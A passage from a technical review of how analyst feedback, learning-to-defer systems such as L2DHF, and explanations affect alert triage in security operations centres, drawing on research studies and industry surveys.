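The suppression rule hides the VPN attack completely. The benign label leaves it visible but lowers the laptop's score to 0.04, below the threshold of 0.09 that applies when a missed attack is considered ten times as bad as a false alarm. The laptop's score fell because the training step also made failed logins count for less, although they were good evidence. The analyst had not judged the laptop case at all. Real training uses smaller steps and mixes in older labels, so a single label usually has a much smaller effect. But the effects add up, and ten benign labels on identical alerts would lower the VPN attack's score to 0.12.

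Correcting the country feature does the least damage, but the harmless alert still scores 0.12, above the 0.09 threshold, so it stays in the queue. Suppression is the only one of the three certain to clear it, which helps explain why busy analysts use it. Ndichu and colleagues list blanket suppression rules among the habits analysts adopt when they face a steady stream of poor alerts, and warn that skilled attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots. A narrower rule could suppress only alerts that involve the exit address, a known device and no successful login.

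None of these corrections would help against an attacker using the employee's own laptop, because the three facts would be the same as in the harmless alert. To tell the two apart, the model needs another fact, such as whether one of the attempts succeeded.

### Labels that reorder the queue

In active learning, the system chooses which cases a person should label, usually the ones that would improve the model most. Active anomaly discovery instead aims to show the analyst as many real anomalies as possible within a limited number of checks, so it presents the top-ranked case, uses the analyst's answer to adjust the ranking, and then presents the new top case.

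Das, Wong and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating Expert Feedback into Active Anomaly Discovery*, started with a detector made of many small ones, each of which measures how unusual a case is from one random angle. The total score is w · z, where z holds the small detectors' scores and w their weights, which are equal at first. After each label, the method looks for the weights that minimise

(C / |A|) × Σ loss(anomalies) + (1 / |B|) × Σ loss(benign cases) + penalty for misordered pairs + ‖w − w₀‖²

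A and B are the sets of cases that the analyst has labelled anomalous and benign. Labelled anomalies should rank in the top 3%, and labelled benign cases should rank below it. A case on the correct side of that cut-off has no loss, and the loss of any other case is its distance from the cut-off. Das and colleagues set C to 100, so an anomaly below the cut-off is weighted far more heavily than a benign case above it. The third term adds a penalty when a benign case scores higher than an anomaly. The last term keeps the weights close to their starting values w₀, so that a few labels can't badly degrade a detector that already worked fairly well.

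The detector with feedback always found more anomalies than the same detector without it. However, the feedback came from the dataset's labels instead of a human expert, and only one of the datasets, KDD-Cup-99, was about network intrusions. Others were about abalone and mammograms.

*Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection* (Das, Wong and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to isolation forests. An isolation forest splits the data at random, with questions such as "more than 12 failed logins?", until each case is alone. Unusual cases need fewer splits, so a short path through the trees means a high anomaly score. Feedback changes how much each split counts but leaves the splits themselves unchanged. In some tests, this doubled the number of anomalies found.

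Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2018), in *Feedback-Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization*, replaced the optimisation problem with a much simpler step. Each branch in the forest starts with a weight of 1, and a case's score is minus the sum of the weights along its path. In the simplest version, a label changes the weight of every branch on that path:

new weight = old weight − η × y

Here y is +1 for an attack and −1 for a benign case, η is 1, and negative weights become zero. The first benign label on a path doubles its weights, which makes the path "longer" and the case less suspicious. An attack label cuts them to zero. The scores of other cases also change, in proportion to how much of the path they share.

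Siddiqui and colleagues tested this on logs from three computers that a hired team had attacked in a DARPA exercise. About 50 of the tens or hundreds of thousands of programs, files and connections on each machine belonged to the attack. A simulated analyst checked the top-ranked item each time:

| Computer | Checks until first malicious item, no feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Host 1 | 42.7 | 2.7 |
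| Host 2 | 61.8 | 8.1 |
| Host 3 | 41.4 | 21 |

These averages over ten runs show how much correct labels can help when attacks are rare. The method is still used in other fields. *SNAD* (2026) describes astronomers who use active anomaly discovery, with experts in the loop, to look for scientifically interesting objects.

### One analyst at Microsoft

The outcome was more mixed when a real analyst supplied the labels. In *Detecting Cyber Attacks Using Anomaly Detection with Explanations and Expert Feedback*, Siddiqui, Stokes and colleagues (2019) collected two weeks of data from more than two million computers. They counted 23 kinds of activity per half-hour, including successful and failed logins, and ranked the results with an isolation forest. Each top-ranked case came with the three counts that contributed most to its score. One professional analyst investigated about 20 cases a week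 alongside their normal job, using richer logs than the model had.

The researchers updated the model after each batch. They then started a second round from the original model:

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round: attacks | 1 | 9 | 20 |
| First round: false positives | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Second round: attacks | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second round: false positives | 10 | 17 | 23 |

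The first round went from 1 attack to 20 in three batches, but all the attacks were of one type, password guessing against remote desktop connections. The feedback had taught the model to find more of what the analyst had already found. For the second round, the researchers deliberately labelled those attacks as false positives to push the model towards something new. It found network port scanning, but only three attacks in total, along with 50 false positives.

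In that second round, the label "false positive" meant "show me something else". This is reasonable in a short hunt for new attacks, but a production model that kept those labels would learn to rank password guessing as harmless.

The study had no comparison group without feedback and did not measure the explanations separately, so it can't show how much the feedback or the explanations contributed. It also left out every case the analyst marked "unknown", so the model learned nothing from what were probably the hardest cases.

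### Correcting the reason as well as the verdict

A benign label marks the model's verdict as wrong but does not identify the faulty part of its reasoning. In the isolation forest, the label changes every branch on the path, including those that split on failed logins. The 2018 study by Siddiqui and colleagues lists feedback on the explanations themselves as future work.

*HURRA! Human readable router anomaly detection* (2021) describes a system that takes a step in this direction for faults in network routers. For each measurement j, it counts the past cases n(j) in which the measurement was present, the cases n⁺(j) in which experts blamed it, and the cases n⁻(j) in which it looked at least as abnormal as something they blamed but they ignored it. The two rates are

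K⁺(j) = n⁺(j) / n(j) and K⁻(j) = n⁻(j) / n(j)

The system moves measurements with a high K⁺ up the list it shows the operator, and those with a high K⁻ down. If analysts had ignored "new country" in 15 of 20 login alerts, its K⁻ would be 0.75, and the country would appear lower on the next alert. This improves the display and could save an analyst some time. But a fact that analysts usually ignore may matter in the next attack, so a SOC would want to keep it visible. ContextBuddy, a research assistant for SOC analysts, similarly learns from past investigations which facts to show.

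Another option is to turn the analyst's reason into a readable rule. *ALARM* describes a system for detecting financial fraud in which analysts explore anomalies that come with explanations and then design new detection rules. A colleague can read such a rule, test it on old cases and delete it later, none of which is easy with a weight inside a forest model.

Opaque models are harder to correct. One approach is to train the model on copies of the alert with a different country but the same verdict, so that it learns to give the country less importance. This would be wrong for the VPN alert, because the mistake was in the location data and a new country is still useful evidence for every other address. The analyst should correct only what is wrong, whether that is the fact or the model's use of it.

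Analysts' reasons can also be wrong, as they often were at the European SOC that Moosmann and colleagues studied. A wrong reason can do more harm than no reason at all, because the system may apply it to many other alerts.

### Instructions to a language model

With a language-model agent, the analyst can write the correction in plain words: "This address is our VPN exit, so ignore its country. Still check the device and look for a successful login." Albanese and colleagues set out several ways for an agent to make use of such feedback:

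- The text can go into the prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each task.
- The system can store it and retrieve it when a similar alert arrives.
- Analysts can write critiques of the agent's answers to guide improvements.
- Developers can fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on corrected examples.
- People can rank alternative answers, and the model can train on those preferences.

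A prompt is the quickest to change and the easiest to undo, and some centres let analysts write their own. But a written instruction is less predictable than the country entry in the points table. The agent might apply it too widely and treat all VPN traffic as harmless, or give it little weight when other evidence looks alarming. With retrieval, the search might also fail to find the note. Fine-tuning can affect many alerts at once, and a single bad correction is difficult to remove afterwards. With any of these methods, a centre can check the result by running the agent on both the old VPN alert and a made-up attack through the same exit.

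Albanese and colleagues propose that analysts and agents work as a team and help each other. Much of what analysts know is tacit, meaning they use it but cannot put it into words. A researcher trained in anthropology would sit in the SOC and take notes while analysts work with the agent, and the notes and transcripts would become training material. In return, the agent would search far more data than a person could and suggest lines of investigation, with evidence that the analyst can check.

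If analysts reject a plan that relied on bad information, the source of that information would also lose reputation. In the login example, the database that placed the VPN exit in the wrong country would carry less weight next time.

Albanese and colleagues mainly offer a vision, supported by a preliminary case study. They suggest testing each updated agent against its predecessor on new tasks, for example by counting how many exchanges an analyst needs to get something useful. That count would measure convenience better than correctness. They also warn that an agent trained on analysts' feedback could reinforce or amplify the analysts' biases.

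### Learning when to ask

A simple system asks a person whenever its confidence is low. This wastes time if the person is no better at that sort of alert. Learning to defer, which *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing, takes the person's strengths into account. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define the quantity to minimise as

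L(h, r) = E[ (1 − r) × cost of the model's verdict h + r × cost of the expert's verdict ]

where E is the average over cases, and r is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it decides alone. The expert's cost can include a charge c for their time. If every wrong verdict costs 1, the best policy is to defer when

P(model's best verdict is right) ≤ P(expert is right) − c

For the original login alert, the model's best verdict is "benign", with a 0.62 chance of being right. If analysts get such alerts right 83% of the time, asking one is worthwhile as long as c is no more than 0.21. Once the analyst has corrected the country, the model's chance of being right rises to 0.88, and the system would close the same alert without asking. If missed attacks are worse than false alarms, the system has to compare expected losses instead, and it may well keep asking.

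The system doesn't know these probabilities, so it has to learn them. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as an extra answer that the model can give, and train with

loss = −log s(correct verdict) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log s(defer)

where s is the share of confidence that the model gives to each answer. When the expert was wrong, only the correct verdict reduces the loss. When the expert was right, deferring reduces it too.

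Training the verdicts and the deferral rule together lets a simple model specialise. Mozannar and Sontag give the example of two groups of cases that one simple model can't fit at once. The model does badly on both groups when trained alone, but training it with an expert who is good at one group lets it fit the other. In a SOC, such a model could do worse if the analysts it was trained with left.

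A centre that buys its detector usually can't retrain it. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) covers a two-stage method that suits this case because it trains the predictor first and the deferral rule afterwards. The method also allows for several experts with different costs, such as tier 1 and tier 2 analysts.

The larger obstacle is that Mozannar and Sontag's loss requires both the expert's verdict and the true answer for each training case, but a SOC often has only the analyst's verdict on record. If that verdict is also used as the true answer, the analyst appears to be always right.

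### L2DHF: twelve weeks with a perfect analyst

*Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) presents L2DHF, a system that keeps adjusting its rule for deferring alerts to analysts as they respond. Four classifiers vote on an alert's priority: critical, high, medium, low or normal, where normal means no threat. If an analyst has already judged an identical alert, the stored verdict replaces the vote. Otherwise another model, the deferral agent, either accepts the priority or sends the alert to an analyst.

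The deferral agent learns by trial and error from rewards. When it sends the analyst an alert with a wrong priority, it earns 9 points if the alert turns out to be critical, 7 if high, 5 if medium, 3 if low and 1 if normal. It loses 5 points if the priority was already right. Based on the immediate reward alone, the agent gains on average from sending an alert that turns out to be critical if the chance that its priority is wrong is above 36%. For a normal alert, that chance must be above 83%. Accepting a priority earns zero even when it is wrong, because nobody checks it.

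The researchers simulated 12 weeks of alerts from UNSW-NB15 and a similar public dataset, CICIDS2017, at about 400 alerts an hour. A single simulated analyst spent 48 minutes of each hour reviewing alerts, taking 4.5 minutes for a critical alert and 1 minute for a normal one. The analyst's answers came from the datasets' true labels, so they were always right.

The three baselines were the classifiers' vote with no analyst, a fixed rule that deferred an alert when fewer than three of the four classifiers agreed, and a deferral agent without the classifiers' initial priorities. The table omits the third because it left 93.5% of the UNSW-NB15 alerts and 84.4% of the CICIDS2017 alerts unprocessed.

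| Dataset and true priority | Classifiers alone | Fixed deferral rule | L2DHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15, critical | 84.1% | 86.4% | 97.7% |
| UNSW-NB15, high | 91.8% | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| UNSW-NB15, medium | 95.4% | 96.0% | 99.2% |
| UNSW-NB15, low | 39.0% | 49.6% | 92.5% |
| UNSW-NB15, normal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CICIDS2017, critical | 62.4% | 60.0% | 100% |
| CICIDS2017, high | 93.2% | 93.7% | 100% |
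| CICIDS2017, medium | 71.8% | 75.8% | 99.4% |
| CICIDS2017, normal | 96.8% | 99.9% | 95.2% |

The deferral figures cover only the alerts that each system had time to process. L2DHF processed 98% of alerts on UNSW-NB15 but only 10% on CICIDS2017, including 348 of 553 critical ones. The other 205 critical alerts kept the priority the classifiers had given them. If those are counted at the classifiers' average accuracy, L2DHF's accuracy on critical alerts falls from 100% to about 86%, still far better than the fixed rule's roughly 60%.

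Much of the gain comes from simulating an analyst who is always right. On UNSW-NB15, L2DHF deferred an average of 14 alerts an hour, or about 28,000 over the 12 weeks. The data contained about 90,000 alerts on real threats, so the analyst supplied correct answers for up to a third of them. L2DHF did choose useful alerts to defer, but an analyst who is right 83% of the time would assign the wrong priority to about 17% of them.

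On CICIDS2017, L2DHF produced 992 false positives, about half as many as the classifiers alone (2,068) but far more than the fixed rule (48). L2DHF directed the analyst's time to more serious alerts, and labelled only 3 threats as normal, compared with 2,816 for the fixed rule. For most centres, missing fewer threats is probably worth the extra false positives, but these results are weak support for using L2DHF to reduce false alarms.

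Jalalvand and colleagues also report that L2DHF's deferrals on UNSW-NB15 fell by 37% over time, from 16 an hour in the first 500 hours to 10 in the last 500. Their introduction presents this fall as an improvement on the baselines, but the fixed rule deferred far fewer alerts than L2DHF on this dataset, though it was less accurate. On CICIDS2017, L2DHF's deferrals stayed at 13 an hour.

Some of the fall may come from the deferral agent making fewer random, exploratory choices rather than from better judgement. The share of these choices drops from 75% at the start to about 7% at the end. The stored verdicts also keep repeated alerts from reaching the analyst. The study doesn't separate these effects from what the agent learned about when to ask.

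### How corrections go wrong

In L2DHF, an analyst's stored verdict overrides the classifiers whenever an identical alert appears, and the system has no way to revise it. If a tired analyst marked a critical alert as normal, the system would hide identical alerts indefinitely. Jalalvand and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest having several analysts review a verdict before the system stores it, or having experts audit the stored verdicts regularly. Either measure would take up some of the time the system saves.

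Correct labels can become wrong when the network changes. If the company changes VPN provider, a stranger may get the old exit address while it is still listed as the company's own. A suppression rule for that address would be worse, because it would hide any attacks by the stranger, and no alert would prompt anyone to reconsider the rule. Each rule needs an owner, a written reason and an expiry date. Exceptions in Microsoft Sentinel expire after 24 hours by default, which is inconvenient for a permanent VPN exit but means that a forgotten rule stops by itself. Retraining on recent labels can help a model keep up, but the model will still lag behind any sudden change.

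Alerts that nobody opens cause a different problem. Ndichu and colleagues distinguish an alert's true label, the label an analyst gives it, and the absence of any decision. A database of closed tickets can easily conflate the three. Under a resolve-benign protocol, the system closes an unopened alert and records it as benign, and the next version of the model trains on that record as if a person had confirmed it. The model then becomes more confident that the attacks it missed are benign. AACT, a triage system that trains on analysts' past decisions in a working centre, also depends on what such records mean.

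The remedy is to send analysts a random sample of closed alerts without showing them the system's verdict. Only a random sample can give an unbiased estimate of what the system misses, but analysts may have to check many alerts to find a single attack. If 1% of closed alerts are attacks, a check of 50 has only a 39% chance of finding at least one, and a 95% chance requires about 300. A lower attack rate requires a larger sample.

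Attackers may also try to influence the data that a system learns from.

### What simulated analysts leave out

Jalalvand and colleagues used a simulated analyst because this kind of learning needs hundreds or thousands of responses, and real analysts' time is scarce. The choice is understandable, but the simulated analyst works 48 minutes of every hour, day and night, for 12 weeks, and is as quick and accurate on the last review as on the first. A real analyst would probably make more errors late in a shift or during a flood of alerts, when the system most needs good feedback.

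Real analysts also disagree. If one marks the VPN alert benign and another calls it suspicious, active anomaly discovery has to place the same case both above and below its cut-off. The method will produce a compromise, but the analysts may have disagreed because only one of them knew about the VPN. A note about the address, unlike more labels, would resolve that.

The most serious omission is that analysts may defer to the classifiers' ratings. Suppose the classifiers rate a critical alert as normal, the deferral agent sends it for review, and the analyst agrees with the rating because it is already on the screen. L2DHF would record the rating as confirmed and penalize the deferral agent 5 points for deferring the alert. After enough of these penalties, the agent would stop sending such alerts for review. Deferrals would fall and the analyst's agreement rate would rise, but the attacks would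 still be classified as normal.

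## What analysts say in interviews and surveys

Since 2022, several research groups have asked security analysts what is wrong with their alerts and which explanations would help, and security companies now regularly survey analysts about AI. The answers are fairly consistent about what analysts want from a model, but they are much weaker evidence on whether analysts would make better decisions if they got it.

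### The analyst behind "99% false positives"

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 in seven security operations centres, five in the UK, one in Bulgaria and one in India. Five of the seven centres sold monitoring to other organisations. The researchers recruited people through senior managers they already had links with, so the sample was not random.

In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. Five agreed that the tools frequently miss attacks, six disagreed and the rest were neutral. Analysts see every false positive in the queue but may never learn about a missed attack, so they can judge how often the tools raise false positives better than how often they miss attacks.

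The 99% in the paper's title is one lead analyst's estimate. Other estimates varied widely. One survey respondent said that one in every 100 alerts they investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in every 200. The finding that most false positives are benign triggers is also based on what interviewees said, not on a count.

One security operations centre had a customer that sold a product called a "drop table", probably a folding side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alert. The centre couldn't switch off the rule because it also catches real attacks. Another team investigated a lot of strange traffic before learning that someone had installed a new security tool without telling them, and the networking team, who sat next to them, didn't know about it either.

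Analysts' verdicts also depend on who they work for. Those who monitor other companies' networks said they escalated doubtful alarms because missing one could make them look incompetent or lead to a fine. A model trained on their escalations would learn some of this caution.

From the complaints, Alahmadi and colleagues drew up five properties that a good alert should have:

- **Reliable:** it rests on signs that don't change every week, as malicious addresses do, and targets a specific kind of attack.
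- **Explainable:** it gives a reason for firing that a security analyst can understand without training in AI.
- **Analytical:** it supports the analyst's own line of questioning, for example by linking data that the analyst can search.
- **Contextual:** it takes account of facts about the organisation, such as a customer whose network is quiet on Fridays.
- **Transferable:** the tool can adapt to each organisation's network.

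The researchers compiled this list of properties, and the analysts did not rank them. Only two of the 20 survey respondents used machine-learning tools, and the interviews were mostly about rule-based detectors and SIEM platforms. The list is therefore good evidence about alerts in general, but applying it to learned models is a recommendation rather than a finding. Alahmadi and colleagues also warn that analysts should not trust an AI system completely, however good its explanations are.

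The same complaints still appear in Splunk's *State of Security 2025* (2025), in which 59% of respondents said they had too many alerts and 55% said they had too many false positives. Splunk has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a SIEM platform, but its figures are consistent with what the interviewees said.

### SHAP and LIME in front of ten practitioners

In *Towards XAI in the SOC*, Eriksson and Grov (2022) tried out explanations on ten people who worked in or supported one Norwegian SOC. They trained a neural network to detect reconnaissance, in which an attacker maps a network before breaking in. Each participant saw a rule-based alert for a port scan and its rule, as well as a model's alert with no explanation, with a LIME explanation and with a SHAP explanation. The explanations listed the three inputs with the highest scores.

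Participants liked seeing inputs they would otherwise have ignored. One said the methods sped up the work by showing values "I never would have thought of checking". But as a group, they didn't think either kind of alert was faster to analyze than the other. They thought the model's alerts required more skill to read and gave too little explanation and control to base a decision on. They also couldn't see how to change the model's future verdicts.

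Some of the new insights may not have been real. One of the three inputs that SHAP highlighted was a packet's "time to live", the same counter that turned out to be a shortcut in the netUnicorn research. It may have been a shortcut here too, because the Norwegian model was trained on the public UNSW-NB15 data. An analyst's interest in a feature, as recorded in an interview, doesn't show whether the feature would help on the centre's own network.

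Eriksson and Grov had planned to hide the details of the model from analysts, but many participants wanted more information about it than SHAP and LIME could provide. Participants also asked for the past precision of the rule or model behind each alert. Analysts need this track record to decide how far to trust a verdict, and neither method provides it.

### Explaining the attack or explaining the model

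Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 practitioners. Seven were managers and only two were security analysts, so the findings reflect the views of people who buy, build and run tools more than those of people who triage alerts all day.

These practitioners said they would drop a tool that produced too many false positives, but not one that missed attacks. They reasoned that every tool misses some attacks and that another tool may catch them. If buyers generally think this way, vendors have a strong reason to reduce false positives even if their tools then miss more attacks.

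The participants did not always find rules easier to understand than learned models. One manager described tracking down the author of a rule to ask what it meant. Colleagues may not understand a rule that its author finds readable, which weakens the case for readable models in centres that don't document their rules.

Mink and colleagues then described four kinds of explanation and asked whether each would help:

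| Explanation | Thought it would help (of 18) | Would use it to check the model |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | 15 | 7 |
| Confidence score | 14 | 6 |
| Similar past examples | 16 | 3 |
| Highlighted history of the file or address | 16 | 2 |

Nearly all participants welcomed the explanations at first. Ten wanted to use them to check whether the model was correct, and nine wanted to use them to understand the attack. Similar examples and highlighted information could help analysts understand the attack, but nobody said a confidence score would. One manager compared an alert from a machine learning model to a car's "check engine" light, which leaves the driver to find out what is wrong.

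Some participants had more basic doubts. One manager had never met an analyst who acted on an alert without investigating it. If analysts always investigate, an explanation is useful only if it shortens the investigation. A security engineer worried that a wrong explanation could persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack. Another manager thought that suggested actions might conflict with the centre's playbooks, which set out approved responses. Two participants thought none of the four explanations would be enough.

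Ndichu and colleagues reviewed research with similar findings. They list three persistent barriers: explanation tools connect poorly to other systems, don't use the concepts analysts work with, and slow down live investigations. Language models may help with the second barrier. In one study they describe, researchers gave a language model extra facts about the network protocol and the surrounding activity, and analysts judged its explanations more accurate and useful than those it produced without these facts. However, explanations that analysts rate more highly might not lead to better verdicts.

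### What each tier wants

*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) is the largest academic study of this kind. It draws on 248 survey responses and interviews with 24 analysts on four continents: nine in tier 1, eleven in tier 2 and four in tier 3. The survey included screenshots of dashboards with feature attributions, confidence scores and attack timelines. Some interviewees also commented on explanations that a language model had written for made-up alerts.

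Tier 1 analysts wanted a short summary, any match with a known threat, and a recommended next step. Tier 2 analysts wanted to know how several alerts formed one attack. Tier 3 analysts wanted to see how the model worked, including its uncertainty and how its behaviour changed over time. The tier 3 finding is very tentative because that group had only four people.

The differences are plausible because the tiers do different work. During triage, one analyst said, "I ignore lengthy explanations." The same analyst might want far more detail when writing up an incident. The Norwegian participants may have asked for more information about the model because they were discussing one alert in an interview, without a queue of alerts waiting.

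Analysts across the tiers wanted facts about their own organisation, such as the company's ownership of the VPN exit. One complained that a popular detection product lacked this perspective and said adding it would work "wonders". Several analysts also wanted to challenge, annotate or suppress explanations.

Rastogi and colleagues propose CORTEX, a system that would adjust explanations to the analyst's tier, the urgency of the alert and the stage of the investigation. It would start with a summary and let the analyst open further layers. This would save time, but if tier 1 analysts, who close most alerts, see only a summary and a recommended action, they have less evidence with which to notice that the recommendation is wrong. The interviews can't measure this risk.

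### Accepting a less accurate model

Rastogi and colleagues report that participants were willing to accept the outputs of a less accurate model if its explanations seemed relevant and came with evidence. This is a sign of demand for explanations, and there is a good argument for preferring them even at lower accuracy.

A less accurate model can be the better choice if its explanations help analysts catch its mistakes. Suppose an opaque model gets 95 of 100 verdicts right, and analysts accept them all because they can't spot the errors. A second model gets only 90 right but shows its evidence, so analysts catch eight of the ten errors without overturning any correct verdicts. Analysts using the second model end up with 98 correct verdicts.

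But if the explanations make the ten errors look as convincing as the correct verdicts, analysts will accept the errors too, and the team gets 90 right. Analysts might be equally willing to use the model in both cases. "Relevant and evidence-backed" describes how an explanation seems to the reader, and a wrong verdict can come with accurate, relevant log lines. A vendor could therefore win analysts over by improving the explanations without fixing the errors.

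There is little evidence for the finding. The paper gives no survey percentages for it, and the interviewers did not show analysts models of different accuracy to see which they would accept. The clearest support is one analyst's remark that extra information with "60%" accuracy could still save time almost 60% of the time. The analyst expected to learn from experience to recognize when the information was wrong, which is optimistic because analysts often never find out whether an alert they closed was an attack.

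### A curve without a fall

Rastogi and colleagues also propose a "trust–explainability curve". Trust starts low when a model gives no reasons, rises with a moderate amount of detail, and falls when there is too much. To draw it, they divided the interviews into short statements and coded each for the level of detail it concerned and the trust it expressed. Their published table has 20 of these ratings, from ten analysts, with trust scored out of 10:

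| Level of detail | Number of ratings | Range of trust scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 4–5 | 4.8 |
| Medium | 10 | 6–7 | 6.5 |
| High | 6 | 8–9 | 8.3 |

The published trust scores rise throughout, so they don't support the fall in the second half of the published curve, which is plotted on a scale of 1 to 5. Rastogi and colleagues left some ratings out of the table for lack of space, and those may include lower scores at high levels of detail. Some interviewees did say that wordy or obscure explanations would make them doubt a system or ignore it.

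The rise is also doubtful, because the researchers assigned the scores themselves and gave similar remarks different ones. They coded one analyst's praise for "immediate action steps" as high detail with a trust score of 9, and another's praise for an "immediate action box" as medium detail with a score of 7. Too much detail could plausibly put analysts off, but the curve is a hypothesis and not a sound basis for deciding how much to show.

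The paper also describes a pilot in which analysts triaged ten alerts with basic explanations or with CORTEX. With CORTEX, average triage time fell from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes, and analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, up from 64%. That match helps only if the model's confidence is well calibrated. The paper doesn't report how many analysts took part or whether they made more correct decisions with CORTEX.

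### Adoption and reliability in the 2026 surveys

The interviews mostly predate the spread of language-model agents, so the more recent evidence comes from industry surveys. The SANS Institute, a security training company, surveyed 536 practitioners and, separately, 57 security leaders for its sponsor-supported *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (2026), published in July. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges* (2026), 78% of organisations actively used AI in their security strategy, up from 50% in 2025. The share reporting significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats rose from 45% to 63%.

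More people were using AI and so had a chance to see it fail, and they were probably giving it harder work, so this doesn't mean the tools got worse. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) reports that the main complaints were about false positives, difficulty with new threats, and confident answers that turned out to be wrong. Practitioners were comfortable letting AI classify threats or prioritise vulnerabilities, but much less comfortable letting it confirm that an alert was a real attack. That is a problem for the use of triage agents, since confirming attacks is a large part of what they are meant to do.

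SANS also runs a separate survey of SOCs, reported in Crowley's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026). SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) reports that 86 of the 444 respondents were SOC analysts and that only about 150 people completed the section on satisfaction with technology. The survey found that 79% of SOCs used AI tools but only 36% had built them into defined workflows. Practitioners again complained of unconnected alerts and too little shared context.

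Vendors distribute the SANS survey report and draw their own lessons from it. Swimlane sells AI-powered automation, and its download page, *2026 SANS Security Operations Center (SOC) Survey* (2026), presents the findings as gaps that this automation "is built to close." Elastic, which sells AI agents that show their evidence, warns on its page for the same survey (2026) that the biggest AI risk is an analyst who trusts a bad tool.

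*Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports on a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells an agent that investigates alerts. According to the survey, 39% of respondents had AI in full production and 55% of alerts were never investigated. The second figure helps Dropzone market its product. Many centres surely leave alerts unopened, but their own ticket records could give a better count than a survey.

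Survey answers also vary with job title. In a Swimlane survey of 500 security staff at US and UK organisations that already used AI, three-quarters of leaders said their organisation had deployed AI extensively across several security functions, compared with about half of practitioners. *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder* (Zorz, 2026) points out that the two groups came from different organisations, so the gap doesn't prove that leaders misjudge their own teams. But a combined adoption figure depends heavily on how many leaders and practitioners took part.

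### Skills and careers

Swimlane's survey, published in September 2026 as *The New SOC Career Ladder*, mainly covers how AI affects analysts' work. *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 88% of respondents said AI had made their job more satisfying, while 24% said it had limited their ability to build skills. Among those who said AI had held back their skills, 91% were more satisfied, compared with 92% of those who said it had helped them learn, so a manager who asks only about satisfaction would miss the effect on skills.

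Analysts learn from routine alerts. An analyst who has handled the same harmless login pattern fifty times knows what normal looks like on that network, and needs this knowledge to question a model. The worry is that if an agent closes those alerts, new analysts will get less practice, and a centre may slowly lose the people who can correct the agent. Of the respondents, 47% expected AI to make the profession harder to enter, with 37% expecting higher requirements for entry-level jobs and 10% expecting fewer chances for juniors to gain experience. Another 41% expected new jobs overseeing and checking AI.

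But AI could also help analysts develop their skills. In a 2025 survey by Abnormal AI, another security vendor, 73% of analysts said that manual or reactive tasks were stalling their careers. Analysts probably learn much less from the fiftieth identical alert than from the fifth, and an agent that clears the repeats could leave them time for harder cases. Both surveys recorded what people believe about their skills but didn't test those skills. A centre could test them by having junior analysts triage a set of old alerts without AI every few months.

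### Confidence and correct decisions

Only analysts can say that an explanation takes too long to read, or that an alert lacks a fact they always have to look up. When analysts in different countries, using different tools, all ask for more context about their own organisation, the need is very likely real. Surveys can also record how much analysts say they trust a tool and what stops them from using it.

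Analysts may not always trust AI at the right times. In Swimlane's survey, 92% were confident that they could spot an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation. In the SANS survey, two-thirds of practitioners said AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened more than twenty times. The surveys covered different groups, and some people who were misled may have eventually caught the error. Still, analysts' confidence that they can catch errors doesn't show how many they catch. Moosmann and colleagues found that even sincere accounts of how analysts decide can be inaccurate.

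Organisations often lack the records to settle the question. Nearly half of respondents to the SANS survey said AI had saved time and money by reducing manual work, according to Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*, but fewer tracked the share of real threats it caught. The two-thirds who reported being misdirected also include only those who noticed, since an analyst who closed the alert for a real attack on an agent's advice and never heard about it again would have answered "no".

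## Small experiments on how analysts judge alerts and use explanations

In experiments where researchers know the right answer for each alert, they can count the errors that analysts never learn about. Three such experiments with security tasks had only 12 to 24 participants each. Some of the best evidence on explanations comes from larger studies outside security, in which people solved mazes or judged photographs of meals.

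### Twelve analysts without AI

In April 2025, Moosmann and colleagues tested how well 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in German-speaking Europe could judge alerts without using AI or conferring. The analysts had 30 minutes for six cases that had come up at the SOC some weeks earlier. They had their usual tools, including the SIEM platform and a database of the organisation's machines. For each case, they chose "true alarm" or "false alarm" and wrote down why.

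They got 60 of the 72 verdicts right, got nine wrong and left three blank. Of the 60 right verdicts, 22 came with a correct explanation, 35 with a wrong or vague one, and three with none. The paper puts the share of correct explanations at 31%, 37% and 39% in different places, because it divides the same 22 by different totals:

| Share | Calculation | Cases included |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 22 of 72 | All cases |
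| 37% | 22 of 60 | Right verdicts |
| 39% | 22 of 57 | Right verdicts with an explanation |

The abstract describes the 39% as a share of all explanations, but that figure excludes the explanations for the nine wrong verdicts. Including them gives 22 of 66, or 33%. The case-by-case results also add up to 23 correct explanations instead of 22, so there is a small counting error.

Four of the six cases were false alarms, so an analyst who answered "false alarm" every time would have scored 67% on verdicts, which makes the actual 83% less impressive. The other two cases were a connection to an attacker's control server and a malicious script, and analysts wrongly dismissed them in four of 24 verdicts. Security software had already blocked both, which may have made them seem less important. One analyst justified a verdict with "action was prevented, it is OK".

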